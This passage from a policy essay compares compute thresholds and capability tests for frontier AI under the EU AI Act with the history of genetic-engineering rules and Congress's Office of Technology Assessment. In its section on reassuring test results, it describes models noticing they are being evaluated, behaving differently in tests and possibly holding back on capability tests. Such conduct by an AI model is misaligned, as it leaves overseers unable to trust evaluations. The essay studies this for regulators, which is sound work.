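The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, so someone has to notice the model first. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

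The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the AI Act. The Commission has been slow to use this power, even though it should make the threshold easy to correct. In July 2025 the experts who drafted the risk sections of the EU's code of practice for these models called for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025).

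Bertuzzi (2025) reported later that month that France and Germany also wanted to raise the threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. By the following April, the European Commission had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The official text from late July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

### Too many models

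A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models that had probably passed 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to pass 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many will follow, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) covers both thresholds.

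| Source | Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | Mid-2025 | 33, and 22 uncertain | 2 with estimates that high |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast | End of 2028 | 165 (could reach 306) | 81 (could reach 148) |
| Epoch AI, forecast | 2030 | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

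The ranges are wide because the forecasts depend on how much companies invest and how many of them can afford the largest training runs. Epoch AI expects 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 if investment in bigger clusters stalls, and 528 if investment booms and is spread among many developers. Even 61 is far more than the handful the threshold covered at first.

These numbers somewhat overstate the burden on companies, because a few developers will make many of the models and the European Commission lets a provider use some of the same policies and protections across its models. But regulators have to evaluate each model's abilities. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. With 165 models, that would be between four and five models per person, even if everyone in the unit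 did evaluations.

A legislature would have to raise the threshold almost constantly to keep covering only the leading models. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, so a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be only a tenth of the largest run about eighteen months later.

A compute threshold should rise with the frontier if the concern is new abilities that nobody has prepared for, but it should fall if the concern is a particular danger, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, because better training methods achieve the same ability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for an ability halves every year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would then take only 1.25 × 10^25 in 2028. A government that had meanwhile raised its threshold to 10^27 would be exempting models as dangerous as those it first meant to cover,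 unless people had built good defences by then.

The EU's definition compares each model with the best available, so a rising threshold fits its wording. It fits the American laws less well, since they aim to prevent mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and the size of those harms doesn't depend on what rival models can do. Maldonado is right that these laws would impose audits and reports on many companies whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But raising the threshold would help only if the models it exempted were harmless.

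### Too few models

Training compute also misses models that get their abilities in other ways. In distillation, the simplest example, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the parent), and the student learns much of what the parent can do with a fraction of the compute. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train the parent doesn't count toward the student's total, so the 30-billion-parameter model would still be at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP if it had learned from the 400-billion-parameter one.

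The compute count partly corrects for this by including the compute the parent uses to generate training text for the student, if the developer keeps that text private. This includes compute spent on text the developer discards. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 400-billion-parameter parent would have to generate more than nine trillion tokens to push the student over 10^25 operations. That is well over half of all the tokens the student is trained on.

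A company that releases only a distilled version of its own model might still be covered by the law. The European Commission treats anything a provider develops from the same large training run as the same model, and cites distillation as one reason for this broad view. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge concludes that smaller variants of a covered general-purpose model remain covered. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that leaves out the parent's compute, and no court has settled the matter.

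Neither rule would do much about a rival that trained its own model on a chatbot's answers, a practice called distillation. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally covered distilled models, but legislators removed that clause in March 2026 to match California's wording, as Maldonado notes.

Compute thresholds can also miss reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of working before they answer. This training makes them much better at mathematics and programming. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below the EU's 10^25 threshold because they are small. Yet o1-mini was far better at competition mathematics than GPT-4, a 2023 model that is above the threshold at about 2.1 × 10^25. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in early 2025 that the EU threshold might not capture the source of such abilities unless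 regulators stretched the meaning of "cumulative compute" quite far.

The EU guidelines slightly broaden the measure of training compute to cover all compute that adjusts a model's parameters, including the extra training for reasoning. But the measure can't include the compute a model uses to answer a question, because that comes after training.

This later compute can be very large. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^10 operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 6 × 10^13. If someone has the model attempt a hard problem a hundred times, writing 100,000 tokens each time, the total is 6 × 10^17. That is ten thousand times as much compute for one question, but the model's training compute is still 2.7 × 10^24.

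*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) goes further, arguing that an ability normally needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model makes up the difference with more computation when answering. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the savings surely vary by task. Using that much computation on every question would be too expensive for most businesses, but an attacker who needs only one working method of breaking into a bank may be able to afford it.

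Training compute is still related to ability. When Epoch AI estimated models' compute from their test scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would be impossible if the two were unrelated. But that error is large for a law with a sharp threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but Epoch AI's method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

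### Testing abilities directly

Regulators could avoid the proxy by looking at what a model can do. Leading developers already do this under safety frameworks they write for themselves, which resemble capability-triggered rules. Each framework lists some dangerous abilities, the level of each that would require extra protection, and what that protection would be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. Testers might ask a model to explain why a laboratory procedure failed, or give it a simulated network to break into. They might also compare plans made by people with the model's help to plans made by people with only the internet.

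These thresholds began to have practical effects in 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it had designed for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. The company strengthened its defences against theft and added filters to block a narrow range of questions about such weapons. In July, OpenAI put similar safeguards on ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having reached its "High" level in biology.

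Neither company had established that its model had reached the capability threshold. Anthropic said it could not rule this out, and OpenAI described its decision as a precaution. Adding safeguards when a test is uncertain is reasonable, because a mistake would be much worse than having extra safeguards. This approach also allowed both models to go on sale roughly on schedule.

Tests for dangerous abilities can miss problems with how a model behaves. Suppose a developer finds shortly before a release that its new model is no better at biology or hacking than the last one, but deceives users more often and does things nobody asked it to do.

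A rule based only on dangerous abilities might let the developer release this model, and regulators couldn't judge its honesty from its training compute. To catch the problem, they would have to require tests of how a model behaves as well as what it can do.

This would be a good time to shelve the model by Collingridge's reasoning, because customers would not yet have built anything on it. But under a voluntary framework the developer writes the standard, runs the tests and judges the results. It might decide against shelving the model if it were short of money or a rival were about to overtake it.

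### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

A test result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities, a process known as elicitation. They may need to try many instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, or retrain it on examples of the task. Anderljung and colleagues list several such techniques that people developed after models were on sale. Evaluators with a week and a small budget may conclude that a model can't break into a network when a patient attacker could get it to do so.

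The compute a model uses to answer makes this worse. A model might fail a problem on its first attempt but solve it once in a hundred attempts, which would be enough for an attacker who can check whether each attempt worked. Evaluators should therefore report how much compute they allowed, and ideally how quickly the results were still improving when they stopped.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that models were already known to behave differently in testing and after release, and some newer models' output during tests has included comments that they might be under evaluation. Such a comment doesn't prove that the model would have behaved worse elsewhere, but good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model will behave after release.

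A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects tests of ability less than tests of behaviour. A model can't fake the ability to break into a network, so a success is convincing even if the model knew it was being watched, but a failure is less convincing because the model might be holding back. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

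Companies may hold back too. If a bad test result brings expensive duties, a developer has a reason to test less thoroughly, stop early or avoid certain questions. The EU's rebuttal procedure creates this incentive directly, because a provider can escape its extra duties by showing that its model performs poorly. Companies also have some reason not to understate their models' abilities, since it would be awkward to tell regulators that a model is mediocre and customers the opposite. But this only applies to abilities that companies advertise, such as programming, and not to knowledge of nerve agents.

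A developer can also rewrite its own framework. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks, and said it would deal with that risk through other policies. It may have had good reasons, since persuasion is hard to measure and whether it does harm depends heavily on the setting. But a regulator would be unwise to rely on a list of dangers that the company can shorten by itself.

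### Compute as a first filter

The usual reply to complaints about compute is that it should be used only to select models for closer examination. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends it as an initial measure for this. Even Ansari, who thinks training compute and ability are no longer linked among the most advanced models, would keep it to screen them. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise legislators to replace the measure itself if it stops working.

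This answers most of the objections well. Compute is the only measure available before a model is trained, when there is nothing to test. Using it as the trigger also weakens the incentive to avoid testing, because the duty to test depends on the size of the training run and not on what the developer already knows about the model. A filter that catches too many models does limited harm if the first duty is light, such as sending a notification and running standard tests.

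Maldonado would prefer Congress to order a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which government experts would update regularly. That definition would be closer to what the laws are meant to address. But someone would have to test each model to find out whether it met the definition, and there are far too many models for that. Regulators would still need an easy way to choose which models to test first, and they would probably end up using compute again.

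Current laws give compute a larger role than that. In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold takes on all the duties for systemic risk unless it successfully rebuts the presumption of risk. Compute is a rough proxy, so a lower threshold that triggered only notification and basic tests would suit it better, with the expensive duties reserved for models whose results were worrying. This would require more evaluators than the European Commission has, and they would need to be good at eliciting models' capabilities.

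A filter also depends on honest reporting. In November 2026, three civil society groups and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding EU duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results, as Uuk reports. Compute is easier to check than test results because a large training run leaves records of chips, electricity and payments.

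To find small but dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, regulators need other warning signs, such as unusually high benchmark scores, a close relationship to a covered model or a very large number of users. The AI Act allows the European Commission to consider these signs when designating a model. But in early 2026, the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year and gave lower priority to further work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold without improving the criteria would exempt more harmless models but would still leave dangerous small models outside the rules.

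## Genetic engineering: rules for the technique or for the product

Governments have used both kinds of trigger to regulate genetic engineering. Some rules apply when a scientist uses a particular technique, such as moving a gene between species, whatever the purpose. Others apply because of what the resulting product is for, such as food, medicine or killing insects. A technique is only a proxy for what an organism can do, so a rule about technique isn't quite a capability-triggered rule. But training compute is also only a proxy for what an AI model can do, and both proxies have gone wrong in similar ways.

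### A moratorium before any accident

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA. They usually copied it by putting it into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have linked DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

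Nobody had been hurt when the letter was written. Its signatories said that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, California, to decide how the work could resume. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, matched to how dangerous an experiment seemed.

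| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that survive poorly outside it |
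| High | Work that could create a severe danger to people or the environment | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

The participants also thought some experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than ten litres of engineered bacteria that made something harmful.

The scheme included weakened strains of bacteria that couldn't multiply outside the laboratory. If air locks and filters failed and the bacteria escaped, they should still die. Berg and colleagues thought such strains could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

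They admitted that their estimates of risk were largely guesswork. They wanted stricter rules at the start, which could be tightened or relaxed as scientists learned more. This came close to what Collingridge would call a corrigible decision, and it sacrificed little because nobody had yet found a practical use for the technique.

James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he heckled that nobody could measure the risks. The historian Matthew Cobb, who recounts this in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), adds that the scientists accepted rules partly because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones.

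### How NIH relaxed its guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, turned the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. In the guidelines, the NIH also told scientists not to release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment.

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA needed revising within six months, according to Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of E. coli, could be made to cause an epidemic.

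Everybody had expected the rules to change often, but nobody had written a procedure for revising them. Public hearings, an environmental impact statement and two lawsuits delayed NIH's revised version until December 1978. Meanwhile, scientists needed NIH's permission for every change to an ongoing project. British officials had chosen to start with minimal rules and develop them case by case, while the Americans had written a long code.

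The 1978 version exempted many experiments and finally included a procedure. NIH had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director then decided. Changes came much faster after that. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, lists them:

- In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies.
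- In November 1980 it lowered the requirements for other experiments and simplified the paperwork.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few similar strains.
- In 1982 the advisory committee considered making the guidelines voluntary, but voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

Most of the needless burden came from the thirty months in which NIH could not correct rules it knew were too strict, so this history does not prove that the original caution was a mistake, as people sometimes claim. A simple revision procedure in 1976 would have avoided much of the delay, even if no one had estimated the risks any better. Fredrickson still thought that scientists had been right to pause and then proceed carefully.

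A more lasting weakness of the guidelines was their limited reach. They were conditions on grants, so at first they bound only laboratories with NIH money. Other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grant holders. Private companies could still ignore them, although most chose to comply. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but neither house voted on any of them. A milder bill in 1980, which would only have required private laboratories to tell the government what they were doing, also failed. Several states and cities passed their own rules.

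### American rules for products

By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to sell engineered organisms or plant them in fields, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had published reports on the new industry. In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws about products instead of a new law about genetic engineering. Under the framework, the FDA oversaw food and medicines, the EPA oversaw pesticides and some microbes, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversaw plants that might damage crops.

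A single product can involve all three agencies. If a company engineers maize to make its own insecticide, the USDA considers whether the plant could become a pest, the EPA assesses the insecticide, and the FDA looks at whether the maize is safe to eat. This division of work suits the agencies' expertise, much as Wang and colleagues recommend for AI.

But an agency can regulate a product only if some fact about it brings it under a law the agency already enforces. USDA relied on its authority over plant pests. Many developers used Agrobacterium, a bacterium that causes a plant disease, to carry new genes into plants, so USDA could treat the results as possible pests. A developer who shot the genes in on tiny metal particles could avoid review. In 2011 USDA decided that it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass made this way, and in 2016 it said the same about a gene-edited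 mushroom that browned more slowly. The system was meant to ignore technique, but whether USDA reviewed a plant came to depend on how it was made, for reasons that had little to do with danger.

Engineered animals fit existing law just as awkwardly. No law dealt with them specifically, so the FDA regulated the DNA added to a fast-growing salmon as a veterinary drug. It approved the fish in 2015, about twenty years after the developer first approached the agency.

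USDA announced in 2004 that it would rethink its rules, then published a proposal in 2008 and a final rule in May 2020, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts. The new rule put more weight on a plant's traits and exempted some changes that conventional breeders could have made. Developers could decide for themselves whether their plants qualified for an exemption.

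The 2020 rule also left a gap. Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture* explains that USDA treated an engineered plant as a noxious weed only if the unmodified version was one too. A harmless crop that became weedy because of its new genes would not have counted as a noxious weed.

A coalition of farming and public-interest groups sued, arguing that the rule was arbitrary, and the court struck it down on 2 December 2024. USDA had spent sixteen years replacing a poor trigger with this rule, which lasted four and a half years. Morrison Foerster's *An Insecure Future* (2024) reports that USDA soon said it would go back to its earlier rules. APHIS (2024), the USDA branch responsible, confirmed that permits and decisions it had already issued remained valid.

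### European rules for the technique

The European Community took the opposite approach in 1990 with two directives, one on containing engineered microbes and the other on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment or selling them. They applied if someone had altered an organism's genetic material in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. A 2001 law kept this test for releases and sales. It covered engineered plants however the developer inserted the genes, so it had no gap like the one for lawn grass. The law required a risk assessment, authorisation and product labels.

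The drafters had to exempt mutation breeding. Since the mid-twentieth century, plant breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the useful ones. This also alters genes unnaturally, but people had eaten the resulting crops for decades.

Gene editing made that exemption hard to defend. With tools such as CRISPR, a breeder can change a chosen spot in a plant's DNA without adding anything from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long record of safety, so gene-edited plants were GMOs. Suppose one breeder irradiates thousands of seeds and finds a mutant that resists mildew, while another makes exactly the same change with CRISPR. Only the first breeder can sell the plant without GMO authorisation, even though the radiation may have caused many other mutations and inspectors may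 be unable to tell the two plants apart.

The judges treated the methods differently because, they noted, the new techniques could produce altered varieties much faster and in much greater numbers than random mutation. Midha, by contrast, doesn't think that speed and scale justify regulating AI models. The judges' argument seems to apply better to the total effect of gene editing than to any one plant, because two genetically identical plants are equally safe to eat.

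The EU has now partly abandoned the technique as its trigger. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) covers plants made with certain new genomic techniques, including gene editing. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* (2026) describes the change as a move from how a plant was made to its final genetic make-up. There are two categories:

- Category 1 plants have limited changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, the law treats them like ordinary plants, though their seeds carry a label.
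- Category 2 plants have more complex changes. They stay under GMO law, with its risk assessments and labels, and individual countries can forbid farmers to grow them.

The European Parliament approved the law on 17 June 2026, and it entered into force on 16 July (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). Most of it will not apply until July 2028, and until then the 2018 ruling still applies to most cases. The European Commission has to write the detailed procedures before that date, and it collected evidence for them in August and September 2026.

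The new test is an improvement, but it doesn't measure danger either. Conventional breeding can produce harmful plants. American growers withdrew the conventionally bred Lenape potato around 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin. Legislators also made an exception based on what the plant does. Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* (2026) notes that Parliament insisted on special treatment for plants engineered to tolerate herbicides. These stay in category 2 however small the genetic change, because critics worry about how much weedkiller farmers would spray on them.

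### Dangerous experiments

While the rules for crops were moving towards the product, American officials were returning to capability as the basis for overseeing research on pathogens. In 2004 a National Research Council committee named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a virus easier to spread. In 2011 two teams altered bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Neither experiment had a product that a use-based rule could cover, and an infected laboratory worker could have started an outbreak.

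Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless, so officials have tried several ways to identify the dangerous research.

| Year | US measure | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Oversight policy, extended to research institutions in 2014 | Work on 15 listed agents and toxins that might have any of seven listed effects |
| 2014 | Pause in federal funding | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread |
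| 2017 | Review before funding, replacing the pause | Work expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous |
| 2024 | Combined policy | Both kinds of research, with a longer list of agents |
| 2025 | Executive order | Suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |
| 2026 | Policy replacing all the earlier ones | Work on any biological agent with one of seven outcomes and serious consequences |

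The expert panel that did the special reviews considered only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, according to Reason (2025). The agencies that funded the research decided which projects needed special review, and the 2024 policy left that decision with them.

The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but the White House issued an executive order the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than a year.

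The resulting policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), forbids federal funding for research that seeks or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it infect new hosts and recreating an extinct one. A new independent body must first review any experiment that might fall into this category. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the review system is in place.

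The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The important change is that the U.S. Government dropped the list of agents. It calls this a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach.

A list is easy to apply but doesn't cover agents left off it. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct, from mail-ordered DNA. Horsepox wasn't among the 15 listed agents. A definition based on outcomes would cover it, but researchers would have to predict what an experiment will do. For example, scientists routinely adapt human viruses to infect mice so that they can test vaccines. This changes which hosts a virus can infect, and researchers would have to judge whether it could also cause serious harm.

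The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the broad definitions could shut down research needed for future outbreaks. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). AI legislators face a similar choice between a compute threshold, which is clear but crude, and the definition Maldonado prefers, which is based on dangerous capabilities.

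In August 2026 NIH proposed a similar change, replacing its old guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, described in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The current guidelines apply when a laboratory uses recombinant or synthetic DNA, so they don't cover work with an unmodified virus, however deadly. The draft would add natural agents that cause human disease and drop engineered plants. NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026) shows that a single member of a laboratory's safety committee could approve some low-risk work, while institutions would have to publish their accident reports online. The comment period closed on 19 October.

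Neither change solves the problem of private research. Institutions that take federal money must check all their biological research against the July policy and report privately funded work that may be dangerous. Laboratories that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping potentially dangerous research everywhere would need further legislation. Congress faced the same gap in the coverage of private laboratories in 1977.

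The policy also exempts purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves certain foreign countries or organisations. Anyone who wants federal money to make the agent still needs approval. The exemption spares a lot of useful research. In October 2026, for example, researchers announced that they had treated a patient with a bacteria-killing virus designed by AI. But the EU's rules for general-purpose models also leave out narrow biological models, so such a model could be covered by neither the policy nor the EU rules.

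### What Asilomar left out

Historians have criticised Asilomar mainly for the questions its organisers kept off the agenda. Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), complained that the meeting dealt with the safety of the new tools, "the means, not the ends". It excluded the genetic modification of people and possible abuses of the research. Another historian, Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*, thinks the exclusions were deliberate. In her account, the meeting was held to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary safety controls.

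Biological weapons were the most serious omission. The organisers left them to the international convention that had banned them in 1972. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. Although a condition on American grants could hardly have stopped that programme, the organisers were wrong to assume that somebody else was dealing with the problem effectively. Johnson records that NIH's advisory committee relied on the convention again in 1982, when it declined to ban the use of recombinant DNA for such weapons.

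They also left out money. A few weeks before the meeting, its chairman, Paul Berg, learned that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had applied for a patent on a central technique. He kept quiet because the news would have made the scientists' self-regulation look like a way to get rich. The patent eventually earned about $255 million, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025).

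Other critics focus more on who took part in the Asilomar meeting. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the meeting strengthened the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules for a new technology. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) accepts that self-regulation may have protected scientists' freedom in the short run, but thinks it led the public to distrust them later.

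These criticisms are fair, but the narrow agenda was also why the meeting produced anything. Participants who returned to Asilomar twenty-five years later agreed that the original meeting had succeeded only because the organisers limited the discussion to safety, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). At an anniversary meeting in February 2025, by contrast, 300 participants from six continents discussed weapons, AI, synthetic cells, ownership and Indigenous knowledge. They produced 27 separate appeals rather than one set of rules, and the organisers published any appeal that a tenth of the participants supported.

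Wiener answered similar criticism of SB 1047 by saying that other bills dealt with the other harms. That is a better defence than the Asilomar organisers had, but only if those bills pass, and AB 2930, which covered automated decisions, did not.

### How well the comparison with AI works

The closest parallel between genetic engineering and AI is the choice between regulating the technique and regulating the product. Rules for the technique covered plants that were no different from ordinary ones, just as a compute threshold covers models that turn out to be harmless. Regulating the product left gaps because some organisms fell under no agency's laws, and a general chatbot similarly falls outside rules about hiring or medical devices. Regulators can usually examine a crop before anyone plants or eats it, so there is less need for rules triggered by the technique. But a dangerous virus can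 escape before there is any product, and a thief can steal an AI model before its release.

Both fields also began with experts who disagreed about risks they couldn't measure. NIH's experience shows that strict early rules don't have to be permanent. But NIH could relax its guidelines quickly because most laboratories used the same strain of bacteria, K-12, so reassuring evidence about it settled about 80 percent of cases at once. AI has no equivalent, because each new frontier model may have abilities that the last one lacked, and good test results for one are weak evidence about the next.

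AI also has no obvious counterpart to the weakened bacteria, which die if they escape. A stolen model works as well on the thief's computers as it did on the developer's.

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, much as biologists wrote their own containment rules, but the companies have a stronger commercial interest in continuing. In 1974 most of the biologists worked in universities on public grants, and even so the discovery of one patent application could have wrecked their meeting. Frontier AI developers depend on releasing models for their income. Cobb argues that people should decide whether to develop a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and that for AI this moment has already passed. His view is too gloomy about regulation in general, given how much Congress changed the already commercial steamboat business in 1852, but he is right that the biologists had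 far less to lose by stopping.

Public funding also made NIH's rules simple to enforce, because a university that broke them could lose its grants. Governments don't pay for most frontier models, so they have no grants to withdraw. They could attach conditions to the AI services they buy, but a developer with many other customers might refuse. An AI rule with the same force as the NIH guidelines would need a statute, and Congress never managed to pass one for genetic engineering.

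The biggest difference between genetic engineering and AI is speed. The FDA approved the first medicine from engineered bacteria, human insulin, in 1982, seven years after Asilomar. The first engineered whole food, a tomato, went on sale in the United States in 1994. ChatGPT had a million users within a week of its launch. When NIH's guidelines were stuck for thirty months, the delay annoyed scientists, but no customers were waiting and no products were spreading unchecked. If the largest AI training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median forecast, they would become about 45 times larger in thirty months.

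## Offices of technology assessment and the record of foresight

The NIH had years to learn which experiments were dangerous before genetic engineering produced many commercial products. Legislators writing capability-triggered rules for AI have less time, so they depend more on advisers who can anticipate developments. From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had an office for this purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

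### How OTA worked

Congress created OTA because its members felt outmatched by the executive branch, whose agencies supplied most of the experts who testified about the technologies those agencies proposed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes one congressman's complaint that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The office had to give Congress early indications of a technology's likely benefits and harms.

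A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policy. OTA could start a study only if a committee chair or the board asked for one, or if its director proposed one after consulting the board. Its second director, Russell Peterson, wanted to set a broad agenda of his own. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, board members resented this and he lasted barely a year. His successor went back to answering committees' requests, which pleased Congress but made it harder for OTA to warn about anything no committee had thought of.

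For each study, OTA's staff recruited an outside advisory panel, hired contractors, held workshops and sent drafts to reviewers. The genetics study described below had sixty reviewers from universities, government, industry and the law. The finished report set out options for Congress without recommending one. A full study could take 18 months or more.

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. Congress capped its staff at 143 from 1985, though contractors did much of the work. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Federal agencies had to give it the information it asked for, and its board could subpoena witnesses. But the law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it had to rely on other people's experiments.

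### A forecast about biotechnology

Thirty members of the House asked for a study of recombinant DNA in 1976, the year NIH issued its guidelines. By the time OTA published *Impacts of Applied Genetics* in 1981, NIH had already relaxed the guidelines for many experiments. The report concluded that the early fears of accidentally creating dangerous microbes were mostly ill-founded, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported at the time, but most biologists in the field already thought so.

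OTA was bolder in forecasting products. Genex, a genetic engineering company, drew up a timetable for more than 100 substances that engineered microbes might make commercially. The timetable left out the time needed to build factories and get regulatory approval.

Some of Genex's medical forecasts were impressive. The company predicted that human insulin, human growth hormone, interferon and a hepatitis vaccine would each take five years to reach the market. The FDA approved insulin in 1982, growth hormone in 1985, and interferon and a hepatitis B vaccine in 1986. But Genex also predicted five years for vaccines against herpes and the Epstein-Barr virus, which causes glandular fever, and neither was on the market twenty years later.

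The forecasts for bulk chemicals were much worse. Genex projected that within 20 years microbes could make every product on its list more cheaply than existing methods. Methane made up nearly half the list by market value, and in 2001 companies still got almost all of it from natural gas wells. The main problem was that the forecast depended on the price of gas as well as on biology, though Genex also had an obvious reason to be hopeful because it sold genetic engineering.

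OTA correctly forecast that genetic engineering would produce medicines before engineered plants and animals, though many of its dates were wrong. Knowing that order would have helped a legislature decide which agencies to prepare. But Congress never passed a law on genetic engineering, so it is hard to find a decision that the forecasts changed.

### A warning about email

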